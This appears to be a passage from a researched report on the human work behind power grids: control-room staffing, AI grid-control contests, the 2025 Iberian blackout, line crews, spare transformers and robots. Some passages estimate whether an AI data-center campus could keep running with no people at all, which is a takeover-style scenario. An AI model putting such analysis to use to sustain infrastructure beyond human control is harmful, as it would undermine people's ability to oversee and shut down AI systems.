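The electricity that power plants supply to a grid has to match what data centers and other customers use from one second to the next. Automatic equipment makes nearly all the fast adjustments. People in control rooms make the slower decisions, such as which lines to switch off and when to cut exports, and they direct the restart if the grid collapses. A few thousand people do this work for all of North America.

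### From milliseconds to hours

| Timescale | Task | Role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection systems disconnect a faulty line or machine | Acts alone |
| Seconds | Generators respond to changes in frequency and voltage | Acts alone |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control corrects the balance of supply and demand | Acts alone, within limits that people set |
| About every 5 minutes | Dispatch software works out the cheapest safe output for each plant | Proposes; a dispatcher can approve or change the result |
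| Every few minutes | Contingency analysis tests what would happen if each major line or plant failed | Informs |
| Minutes to hours | Switching lines, changing exports, cutting off customers in an emergency | Informs, and sometimes proposes; operators decide |

The grid's frequency reflects the balance. It is 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in North America and 50 in Europe. When a large plant trips, the other generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Within seconds, governors on some of them let in more steam, gas or water. With a typical setting, a 5 percent fall in frequency (3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid) would take a generator from zero to full output, so a fall of 0.1 Hz raises its output by about 3 percent of its capacity.

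Governors stop the fall, but the frequency stays a little low. Automatic generation control (AGC), software that adjusts power plants every few seconds, brings it back to normal. It first calculates how far its region is out of balance:

Imbalance = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *β* × (actual frequency − 60)

The constant *β* is the number of megawatts the region should contribute per hertz of error. Suppose *β* is 10,000, the frequency is 59.98 Hz and the region is exporting 200 MW less than planned. The imbalance is −200 − 200 = −400 MW, so the software signals the region's plants to generate another 400 MW. If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers.

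Operators can also order such cuts themselves if they see a shortage coming. They avoided doing so during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, which Robb (2026), the head of NERC, described to Congress as a near miss. About a million people did lose power, but the cause was damage to local networks.

If everyone left the control room, protection systems, governors and AGC would keep working. But AGC can only adjust plants that are already running and can still raise or lower their output. A large grid might set aside several hundred megawatts for AGC, while demand can rise by tens of thousands of megawatts on a summer morning, so AGC alone would probably use up its reserve within an hour or two. If the dispatch software sent its results straight to the plants, the grid might last for days, but it would be vulnerable to the first problem that the software could detect and not fix.

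### The people on shift

NERC requires the operators who run North America's high-voltage grid to hold a certificate. Probably 6,000 to 8,000 people have one, though some are managers or trainers who don't work shifts. The US and Canada have very roughly 1.4 million MW of power plants, so there are about 0.005 certificate holders per megawatt, which is close to the staffing level in control rooms for wind and solar fleets.

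PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM (2023) lists five main jobs in its control rooms:

- The shift supervisor leads the team and is responsible for meeting NERC's standards.
- Power dispatchers watch the transmission lines and control voltage.
- Generation dispatchers balance supply and demand and keep plants in reserve.
- The reliability engineer studies the next day's planned outages and deals with neighboring grids.
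- The master coordinator forecasts demand and schedules power plants for the next day.

Two control rooms at separate sites run in parallel, linked by live video, and either can take over from the other. Each room always has at least one power dispatcher and one generation dispatcher. With one person in each of the other three jobs, the smallest possible shift across both rooms would be seven people. The actual number is probably higher, perhaps 10 to 15.

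Peak demand on PJM's grid is 165,563 MW, according to a presentation by Connell (2025). A shift of seven would therefore handle about 24,000 MW per person at the peak, and a shift of 12 about 14,000.

Each control room post also takes more people to fill than a data center post. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) says operators spend eight weeks a year in training, much of it in simulated emergencies. Covering that time takes about six full-time workers per post instead of about five, so shifts of seven to 12 people would take roughly 40 to 70 workers. A 1,000 MW AI campus's share of that staff would be less than half of one job.

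PJM's staff are only part of the total, because PJM mostly gives instructions. The companies that own the lines have their own control rooms, where other operators open and close the breakers. Even so, there are so few operators that saving labor is a weak reason to automate grid control; speed and the difficulty of the decisions are better reasons.

### Learning to run a power network

Most public research on AI grid control comes from a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), held between 2019 and 2023. The French grid operator RTE started them and built Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020).

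A contestant's program, or agent, has to keep a simulated grid running in five-minute steps as demand, wind and sunshine change. If too much power flows through a line for too long, the line disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The agent can change the output of power plants, switch lines on or off, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, where lines meet at metal conductors called busbars. Moving a line from one busbar to another reroutes power and costs almost nothing, while paying plants to change their output can be expensive.

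Contest scores have generally rewarded agents for avoiding blackouts and keeping costs down. The organizers also tested whether agents would leave a healthy grid alone. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes test runs of one to three days in the 2019 contest, some with no overloads and others with overloads that would go away on their own.

The main difficulty is the number of choices. The 2019 grid had only 14 substations and 20 lines, but *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 possible actions, or 203 after removing duplicates. Those 203 actions can form more than eight million three-step sequences. One of the 2020 grids was larger, with 59 lines, 37 points of demand and 22 generators.

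The winners of the 2019 contest trained a neural network to imitate good decisions, then used it to estimate the long-term value of each action, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The simulator was easy enough to use that a team with no knowledge of power networks also built a satisfactory controller. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organizers' review of the early contests, reports one demonstration of "super-human" performance, though on a simulated grid.

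Agents soon came to share a basic approach. They did nothing until a line neared its limit, then simulated the most promising actions and picked the best. The 2022 winner planned further ahead with a method based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Programs built mainly on expert rules and brute-force search, rather than machine learning, also finished in the top three at several contests.

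Zetto and colleagues compared several types of agent on the 14-substation grid, in simulated periods of 28 days.

| Agent | Average time before a blackout |
|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-learning | 7 hours |
| Does nothing | 2.9 days |
| Standard reinforcement learning, changing plant output | 5.8 days |
| Standard reinforcement learning, changing connections | 11.3 days |
| Improved reinforcement learning with expert rules | 25.7 days |
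| AlphaZero-style search | 26.0 days |
| AlphaZero-style search with a simpler reward | 27.6 days |

The best agent kept the grid running 98.43 percent of the time on average. It was trained with a simple reward for doing so, which worked better than more elaborate scores. Agents learned fastest when their only input was how heavily loaded each line was. Zetto and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reinforcement learning needs some rules from grid experts.

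A score of 98.43 percent would be terrible for a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3 percent of all test runs ended in a blackout, or about one every two and a half years. The test grid is under far more stress than a normal one, since it fails within three days if nobody acts. But the score may overstate typical performance, because it averages the best results from four training runs.

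Real grids are also much larger. PJM's has more than 88,000 miles of lines and nearly 1,500 sources of generation. *State and Action Factorization in Power Grids* (2024) notes that all previous contest entries had severely restricted the actions they considered, even on small grids. Grid2Op also leaves out much of what makes the job hard. It normally calculates only the steady power flows at each five-minute step, not the voltage swings in between, and its simulated breakers never fail.

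### What grid operators have deployed

As of late 2026, no large grid operator was publicly known to let a learned model switch its main transmission lines without a person's approval. Grid operators use a lot of closed-loop control, in which software acts without a person's approval, but most of it uses conventional calculations.

In some parts of France, RTE has installed controllers that each monitor a small area and can switch equipment or reduce wind and solar output when a line is about to overload. They act without human approval, but they calculate each action from a model of the local lines instead of learning by trial and error. RTE's contests for learned agents had the more modest aim of assisting human dispatchers.

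State Grid of China has gone further in testing learned control. A team from its US research institute won the 2019 contest, and late that year State Grid installed a prototype at its Jiangsu province control center to calculate adjustments to voltage and power flow. Little public evidence shows how much authority the prototype had or whether it still runs. Chinese grid companies also widely use conventional automatic voltage control, which recalculates targets every few minutes and sends them to power plants and substations.

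PJM's publicized AI work is in planning, where the company is trying to use AI to connect new power plants faster. A mistake in that work can be caught long before it affects the grid. PJM's automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts the output of power plants, but people make the emergency decisions.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. Voltage rose too quickly for operators to respond, which makes the blackout a useful test of automatic control.

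Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Grid operators can absorb the excess with shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid.

The trouble began with two bouts of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to calm them, reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) blames the blackout on the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability.

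The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, with the more detailed account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
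| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Many wind and solar plants made the problem worse because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced its output just after 12:32, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. As plants disconnected to protect their equipment, they stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and tripped more plants. Several large conventional plants had also absorbed less than they should have.

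Spain had the equipment to absorb more reactive power, but only about 58 percent of its shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Only 27 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last link, far too little time for operators to assess the problem and choose which reactors to connect.

Automatic systems had a mixed record. The load-shedding schemes in both countries worked as designed, but they are meant for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But the lines to France disconnected automatically and in time, which heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* credits with keeping the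 blackout from spreading across Europe.

The panel found no single cause and explicitly avoided assigning liability in its slides. Its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but that more spinning generators to steady the frequency would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

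Two of the panel's main recommendations are to automate the shunt reactors and to have generators respond directly to voltage. Neither needs AI, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the recommended solutions as technology that operators can already deploy.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout, grid operators can bring power in from a neighboring grid or use plants that can start without outside power, known as black-start units. Many of these are hydroelectric stations, which need little more than a battery or small generator to open the water gates.

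A black start goes roughly as follows:

1. The crew or a remote operator starts the black-start unit.
2. Grid operators connect it to a dead line and check that the voltage stays within limits. A long line with no load on it can raise the voltage too far.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, so that the generator can adjust to each one.
4. They send power to larger plants, which may take hours to start.
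5. Once two of these small grids, called islands, have matching frequency and voltage, operators join them together.

If operators add too much demand at once, the frequency falls, the generator trips and they have to start again. At every step, people in control rooms, power plants and local network companies have to act in the right order.

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand in the blackout and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Operators restarted parts of the grid from black-start units while importing power from France and Morocco. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU's agency for energy regulators, mentions hydroelectric plants as one of the power sources used to restore the grid.

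Many attempts to rebuild the grid from within failed. Power Magazine lists Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia among the places where operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas instead. Some black-start units were hard to start. Solar generation that operators could neither see nor control made the islands unstable. Voice links failed at local network companies and power plants, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

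The network collapsed in less than two minutes, and restoring it took more than 15 hours. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. the next day. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that all of Spain's transmission substations had power again by 4:00 a.m. and that 99.95 percent of demand had been restored by 7:00 a.m.

Software could take over much of the sequence. It can already start hydroelectric generators, match frequencies and operate breakers remotely. The problems in Spain were often less predictable, such as a unit that wouldn't start or a plant that nobody could reach by phone. The panel wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and communications that can run for at least 24 hours without outside power or public networks. Those measures would help human operators, and an automated restart would need most of them too.

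An AI campus can keep running through a blackout of this length if it has enough generators and a day's worth of diesel. But with no people anywhere, a single regional blackout could shut down the whole unattended chain for good, because the backup fuel would run out and nobody would be working to restore the grid.

### Should AI have direct control?

Speed is the most obvious argument for direct control. In Spain, a system that had to wait for approval would have been almost as slow as the operators. AI could also search through far more ways of rearranging a grid than a person can, and find cheap ones that avoid paying plants to change their output. Operators' work is getting harder as well. John Moura of NERC said that operators and generators now have to do things they "were never originally designed to do at this scale and pace" (American Public Power Association, 2026).

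These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. Connecting a shunt reactor when the voltage gets too high has to happen fast, but a fixed rule can do it. Choosing among thousands of ways to relieve an overloaded line is complicated, but there is often enough time, several minutes, for a person to check a suggestion. The case for closed-loop AI is strongest when a decision is both complicated and urgent, such as how to stop a cascade that has already begun. In those situations, a wrong action could also do the most damage, and there is the least real experience to learn from.

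An AI could practice on thousands of simulated emergencies, while an operator may never see a major blackout. But its training would only be as good as the simulator. The collapse in Spain lasted less than a third of one Grid2Op step, so an agent trained there would have learned nothing about it. Better simulators exist, but even the models that grid companies use for planning fail to predict some events. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records that, since 2022, data centers and other computing loads have repeatedly disconnected without warning in ways that planning studies did not predict. In April 2026 NERC's board approved its most serious type of alert to tell grid companies to improve their models, monitoring and protection for these loads.

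Operators can be surprised too, and in Spain their fix for one problem made another worse. But they can phone a power plant to check a reading, or try something that isn't in the procedure. If a machine-learning controller assessed the grid's condition incorrectly, it could repeat its mistake across hundreds of substations before anyone noticed. In Spain, badly set generators caused a similar problem, though their automation was much simpler.

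Letting a model act alone would also make it unclear who is responsible for complying with NERC's standards, which at PJM is the shift supervisor. Grid control employs so few people that a company would save little on wages by taking that risk.

Grid operators will therefore probably give AI control in small steps, as Google did with cooling. A model could first make suggestions, then adjust voltage equipment in one area within fixed limits, with conventional controls ready to take over. Voltage control is a natural place to start because software already handles it in several countries and operators can reverse most of the actions within minutes.

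## Line crews, substation technicians and spare parts

Most of the people who keep the grid running work outdoors or in substations, not in control rooms. The US has about 120,000 power-line workers, at least 15 for every certified system operator in North America. Software can often reroute power around a broken line within a minute, but a crew still has to go out and repair it.

### The field workforce

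The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counts 120,170 US power-line workers. Electric power companies employ 57,100 of them, fewer than half, and utility construction contractors employ another 36,320. A power company's own headcount can therefore leave out many of the people who build and repair its lines.

Technicians who look after substations and relays are in a separate category, which also includes some power plant repairers. Wagedex's *Career Outlook*, which republishes federal data, lists 20,720 workers in that category in 2023.

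| Group | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power-line workers | 120,170 | US, official count, May 2023 |
| Substation, power-plant and relay repairers | 20,720 | US, federal data, 2023 |
| Tree crews for power lines | 50,000 or more | US, rough estimate |
| Long-distance gas pipeline staff | About 30,000 | US, rough estimate |
| Local gas distribution staff | About 112,000 | US, implied by official figures, May 2023 |
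| Certified system operators | 6,000 to 8,000 | North America, estimate |

Tree crews are hard to count because official statistics combine them with people who prune trees in parks and gardens. The largest contractor, Asplundh, has more than 30,000 employees, though some work outside the US. Among gas workers, long-distance pipeline staff matter most to power plants, because large plants usually take gas straight from those pipelines. Local distribution staff mostly serve homes and businesses.

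France has a similar balance. Enedis, which runs about 95 percent of the country's local power network, has roughly 40,000 employees, and the transmission operator RTE has about 10,000. Both totals include office staff, so they aren't directly comparable with the US count of line workers. However, RTE probably needs only a few hundred people in its control rooms.

Grid automation has not reduced the number of US line workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 106,060, and that number grew by 13 percent over the next 18 years, while electricity sales grew by only about 5 percent. Some of the job growth was in construction. The number of substation and relay technicians barely changed from the 21,250 the Bureau counted in 2005. Digital relays and remote monitoring may have helped hold that number down as the grid expanded.

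### Replacing a broken pole

Suppose a tree falls on a local line and snaps a wooden pole. The repair goes roughly like this:

1. The crew drives to the site with a bucket truck, which lifts workers to the wires, and a digger derrick, a truck with a large drill and a small crane. A trailer carries the new pole.
2. Workers put up barriers, open switches on either side of the damage, test that the line is dead and connect it to earth. The earth connection protects them if someone's home generator feeds power back into the line.
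3. A tree crew cuts up the fallen tree and clears a path.
4. The digger derrick pulls out the stump of the old pole, drills a hole about 2 meters deep and lowers in the new one. Workers pack soil or gravel around it.
5. From the bucket, workers attach the crossarm, insulators, fuses and, if the pole carries one, a transformer.
6. They join or replace the broken wire, pull it to the right tension and fasten it to the insulators.
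7. They remove the earth connections, close the switches and check the voltage.

This might take four to six people half a day if their trucks can reach the pole. In a swamp or a back garden, they may have to climb the pole and dig by hand. The work is difficult for a robot because almost every site is different, and the damage may have left trees and wires under tension that can spring loose when cut.

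### Hurricane Isaias

A big storm can create thousands of these jobs in one night. Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of October 9, 2026, and left about 950,000 customers without power at the peak, according to *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* (Walton, 2026). On October 12, about 160,000 customers still had no power, most of them in Florida.

Alabama Power, one of the companies affected, began bringing in help and positioning crews and equipment before the storm arrived (Everett, *Alabama Power brings in more than 5,700 additional resources from 25 states*, 2026). More than 7,400 line workers from 28 states eventually joined the company's own crews (EconoTimes, *Alabama Power Completes Isaias Restoration After More Than 400,000 Customer Outages*, 2026). That is more than twice the number of line workers normally employed in all of Alabama, and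 about 6 percent of the national total.

The storm cut power to over 400,000 Alabama Power customers. About 95 percent had it back within 36 hours of the start of the response, and the company finished restoring power on October 14, five days after landfall. Restoring power in Okaloosa County, Florida, where the storm came ashore, also took about five days, according to Crestview News Bulletin's *FPL efforts get Okaloosa County back to full power* (2026).

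Repairs can take longer after a smaller storm if the damage is worse or fewer crews are available. Storms that began on August 11, 2026, cut power to 300,000 customers in northern Indiana, and 75,000 were still without it eight days later. Associated Press' *Tens of thousands in Indiana are still without power* (2026) reports that the city of Gary had about 300 damaged poles and another 44 on transmission lines. More than 600 line workers were there, but the power company did not expect to finish until August 25.

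With no crews, nearly all of these customers would have stayed without power. Ordinary faults would also accumulate between storms. The average US customer loses power for more than a few minutes once or twice a year. If each customer had an average of one outage a year that needed a crew, and the outages happened at random, about 78 percent would still have power after three months without repairs and 37 percent after a year. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out failures of power plants and main transmission lines.

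### A data center's connection to the grid

A large data center is much less exposed to this kind of damage than a house. Most houses get power from a single local line, so one fallen tree can cut them off. A 1,000 MW campus typically takes power from the high-voltage transmission network through its own substation, often over two or more lines. Those lines hang from tall steel towers or heavy poles, and utilities usually keep the ground below them clear of trees.

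The campus's share of the country's line workers is probably a few dozen people. It would use about 0.2 percent of US electricity, and a proportional share of line workers would be about 250 people, but around nine-tenths of US power lines are local ones that the campus doesn't use.

Suppose a campus has two power lines and can run on either one, and each line averages one fault every ten years that needs a crew to repair. After five years without repairs, each line would have a 39 percent chance of being out. If the faults were independent, there would be about a 15 percent chance that both were out. A house that averages one such fault a year would almost certainly have lost power by then.

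But a storm can break several transmission lines at once. In 2021 Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines that supplied New Orleans, and one tower collapsed into the Mississippi River. Burying the last stretch of line would help. The Florida power company FPL said its underground lines performed eight times better than overhead ones during Isaias, as Walton reported. A buried high-voltage cable can take weeks to repair when it fails, though.

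The campus would still depend on the rest of the grid. As local lines failed and other customers disconnected, voltage on the transmission lines would tend to rise, as it did before the blackout in Spain.

### Testing a protective relay

Much of the work in substations is checking equipment that hasn't failed yet. A protective relay, for example, may sit unused for years and then have to detect a fault and trip a breaker within a few hundredths of a second. A typical test has six steps:

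1. The technician gets permission from the control room and confirms that another relay is protecting the line, or that the line is out of service.
2. The technician opens test switches so that the relay can't trip the breaker by accident, and safely bypasses the circuit that measures the line's current.
3. A portable test set feeds the relay small currents and voltages that imitate different faults.
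4. The technician checks that the relay responds at the right level and speed, and that its settings match the engineers' records.
5. If the line is out of service, the relay then trips the real breaker, which also tests the wiring, the battery and the breaker's mechanism.
6. The technician restores the connections, compares the relay's readings with the actual current and voltage, and reports back to the control room.

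Software in the test set takes most of the measurements, but people still make the connections. A mistake in the connections can black out customers or leave a line unprotected.

NERC's maintenance standard generally requires relay tests every six years, or every 12 for digital relays that monitor themselves. Relays could therefore go untested for years before failures became common. The batteries that power them are a weaker point, because many need an inspection every four months. If the battery fails, a working relay may be unable to open its breaker.

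### Replacing a large transformer

A large power transformer can weigh 200 tonnes or more. It has copper windings around a steel core, inside a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. After a serious internal fault, a replacement takes many more people than a relay test:

1. Technicians test the oil and windings to find out whether they can repair the transformer on site.
2. Engineers look for a spare with the right voltages, capacity and electrical characteristics. Many transformers are custom designs, so one from another substation may not fit.
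3. Workers disconnect the old transformer, drain its oil and remove the radiators and bushings, the insulated terminals where the power lines connect.
4. A specialist haulage company brings the new one by ship, rail or a trailer with dozens of axles. It may need road permits and checks on every bridge along the route.
5. Riggers use hydraulic jacks and rails to slide the transformer onto its foundation.
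6. Technicians fit the bushings, radiators and controls, pump out air and moisture, and fill the tank with tens of thousands of liters of oil.
7. They test it, connect it to the grid without any load, and then gradually bring it into service.

Replacing a transformer might take a few weeks if a suitable spare is nearby. It can be much faster if engineers have planned for it. In a 2012 exercise, US crews moved three specially designed spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week.

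### Waiting for parts

A new transformer takes far longer to arrive than to install. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the units that connect power plants to the grid took 144, according to a survey by the research company Wood Mackenzie cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The survey dates from the second quarter of 2025, according to the Chinese finance site CFi.CN (2026), so current waits may differ. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

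Demand for transformers has grown much faster than the capacity to make them. Dunlop reports that US demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025. About 80 percent of large US transformers are imported, and only one US company makes the special steel for their cores. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits even for individual components such as bushings.

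New factories should start production around 2028, but the shortage may get worse first. A Johns Hopkins University study forecasts that supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

Capable robots would not remove this limit, because they can only install parts that exist. Suppose a region has 200 large transformers and 1 percent fail each year, a rate on the high side of typical estimates. Two would fail each year on average, and about five during a 128-week wait for replacements. The region would need nine spares to be about 95 percent sure of having enough for that wait. If the factories stopped, nine spares would last four or five years on average.

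A single campus could do better. If it had five transformers, needed only four and replaced none that failed, the chance of losing two or more within five years would be about 2 percent at the same failure rate. In a world without people, robots could also take transformers from substations that no longer had customers, if the designs matched.

Common parts could run out sooner than large transformers, because a storm uses so many at once. After Hurricane Sally in 2020, crews replaced more than 400 poles, 500 transformers (mostly small ones that serve local lines) and 1,500 spans of wire, according to Alabama News Center (2020). Without deliveries, one such storm could empty a local storeyard.

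### Self-healing circuits

Power companies have automated the first response to many local faults. When a branch touches a line, an automatic switch opens, waits briefly and closes again, since the branch may have fallen clear. If the fault is still there, the switch stays open. On a self-healing circuit, software then locates the damaged section by checking which switches detected the surge of current. It opens the switches on both sides of that section and connects the healthy sections to a neighboring line, often in less than a minute.

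Chattanooga's power company, EPB, installed about 1,200 such automated switches in the early 2010s. During Isaias, Alabama Power's technology limited long outages for more than 69,000 customers and avoided 11 million minutes of lost service, or about 160 minutes per customer, according to EconoTimes. These figures come from Alabama Power and depend on its estimate of how long the outages would otherwise have lasted.

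That was about one-sixth of the number of customers who lost power in the storm. The share was higher, about a quarter, in an earlier outbreak of storms and tornadoes. Alabama Power says the technology kept nearly 28,000 customers from prolonged outages in that outbreak, which affected more than 107,000. The share was probably lower in the hurricane partly because rerouting needs an undamaged line nearby, which is harder to find after a hurricane. In both cases crews still had to repair the damaged sections, and until they did, the circuits had fewer ways to reroute power around another fault.

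### Drones and live-line robots

Inspection is the most automated field task, though crews still make the repairs. Drones look for cracked insulators and loose fittings, so fewer workers have to climb towers or walk the line. Some companies keep drones in docking boxes at substations and launch them remotely.

China is trying to automate more of the physical work. State Grid, its largest grid company, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, according to Li in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. The budget is 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion), including 1 billion yuan for research and training.

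| Robot | Planned number | Average price | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 300,000 yuan | Inspecting substations and lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 600,000 yuan | Handling equipment, responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 5 million yuan | Repairs on live lines |

The plan comes from unnamed sources and covers robots that are not yet in use. China has roughly 100,000 substations, so 5,000 inspection robots, at one per substation, could cover at most 5 percent of them. A four-legged robot would cost 300,000 yuan, about as much as employing a human inspector for a year. State Grid already has some experience with such robots, since a 2023 agreement with the manufacturer Deep Robotics covered more than 1,000 substations.

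Live-line robots work on wires that still carry power, which avoids an outage and keeps workers away from the voltage. In August 2025, a robot in Zhenjiang replaced a damaged insulator on a 10,000-volt line in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot can find wires and plan its own movements. In January 2026, an operator in Gansu province used a remotely controlled robot to strip insulation and fit grounding rings, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026).

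Many of these reports announce a local company's first use of a robot, which suggests deployment is spreading but still at an early stage. A robot first worked in Gansu's high-altitude Gannan area in April 2026, and the stated aim there is "human-machine collaboration" (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company*).

Japan started earlier, with Kyushu Electric Power and the robot maker Yaskawa developing two-armed robots for work on live power lines in the 1980s. In July 2024, West Japan Railway began using a large two-armed machine to maintain the overhead lines that power its trains. A worker in the cab of a truck steers it with a virtual-reality headset while it trims trees or paints steel frames up to 12 meters above the ground.

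These machines are mostly around Level 2 on Microsoft Research's scale. People still drive the truck, secure the site, get permission from the control room and supervise the robot. The jobs described in published reports are planned or fairly small repairs on standing poles. Human crews still clear fallen trees, set new poles and restring the wire after a storm.

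## What happened when sites ran with few or no staff

A pandemic, a lockout and a war have each forced power companies or data centers to run with fewer people than usual, or to keep the same people working without relief. Most kept running, with a core group staying to watch the equipment and handle emergencies while maintenance, training and construction were postponed.

| Case | Usual staff | Staff during the event | Duration | Work put off | Failures |
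|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York grid control, 2020 | Seven operators per shift | Seven per shift, from a closed group of 31 | 8 weeks | Probably training | No major failure reported |
| Data centers, 2020 to 2021 | Varied | Fewer on site, in separate teams | Months | Maintenance, upgrades | About 4% had a related outage in a year |
| Con Edison, 2012 | 8,000 to 8,500 union workers | About 5,000 replacements | 26 days | Construction, some gas work, meter reading | Local outages, two injured managers |
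| Chornobyl, 2022 | Shifts that relieve each other | One shift of about 210, with no relief | Nearly 4 weeks | Moving nuclear material, then repairs | Four days without grid power, after damage to lines |
| Zaporizhzhia, from 2022 | Roughly 11,000 | Less than half within two years | Years | Much preventive maintenance | Repeated loss of grid power, no fuel damage by 2024 |

### Living at the control room

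In March 2020 NYISO, which runs New York's grid, wanted to keep COVID-19 out of its control rooms. Operators need months of training, according to Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, so it could not easily have replaced a sick crew. Thirty-seven volunteers lived in trailers at its two control centers for about eight weeks, starting on March 23. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers. The day shift worked at one center and the night shift at the other, so that an infection in one group would not reach the other.

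NYISO had seven operators on each shift. Covering seven posts around the clock takes 1,176 hours a week, or about 38 hours for each of the 31 operators, an ordinary working week. NYISO had therefore reduced the number of people coming and going, but not the number on duty. Its experience is good evidence that a closed group can run a large grid for two months, but little evidence about whether a smaller shift could.

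Demand was also unusually low, with daily peaks of around 15,000 MW. That made some days quieter, but it raised the voltage, as lightly loaded lines did in Spain in 2025, so operators had to spend more time keeping it within limits.

### Longer hours at nuclear plants

US rules normally limit operators and other key workers at nuclear plants to 72 hours of work in any seven days. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote those rules, it had not considered a sudden and possibly long loss of staff, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption*. In late March 2020, the NRC offered exemptions that let plants schedule workers for 12-hour shifts up to 14 days in a row and for up to 86 hours in a week, as long as each worker had at least six days off in every 30.

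Someone who worked the maximum hours would cover 288 of the 720 hours in 30 days. At that rate, 2.5 people could keep one post staffed instead of the usual five, so a plant could have lost about half its operators without leaving a post empty. Fatigue would have made this risky if it went on for long.

The NRC approved the first work-hour exemption, for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, one day after the request, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Pa. Nuclear Power Plant Gets First NRC Work-Hour Exemption* (2020). The NRC's *Issuance of Exemption in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) was still reporting an exemption in December 2021. But a plant could apply if it only expected to run short of staff, so the exemptions don't show how many plants did run short.

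Plants also put off other work. NRC's *NRR Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Public Health Emergency Response* (2021) reports about 200 pandemic exemptions of all kinds. Besides requests about working hours, the NRC set up fast reviews for requests involving operator retraining and medical examinations, security training, fire-brigade training and emergency exercises. A reactor can run today without this training, testing and practice, and skipping it would matter only in an emergency, if the crew was out of practice.

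### Data centers during the pandemic

Data centers reduced the number of people on site during the pandemic. Many split their staff into teams that never met, sent home anyone who could work remotely, and allowed only essential work in the building. In *Post-pandemic data centers*, a report for the Uptime Institute, Lawrence (2020) found that almost all of them delayed maintenance. In the institute's survey that spring, a third of operators named reduced operations staff as the biggest risk, according to DatacenterDynamics' *What worries data center management most*.

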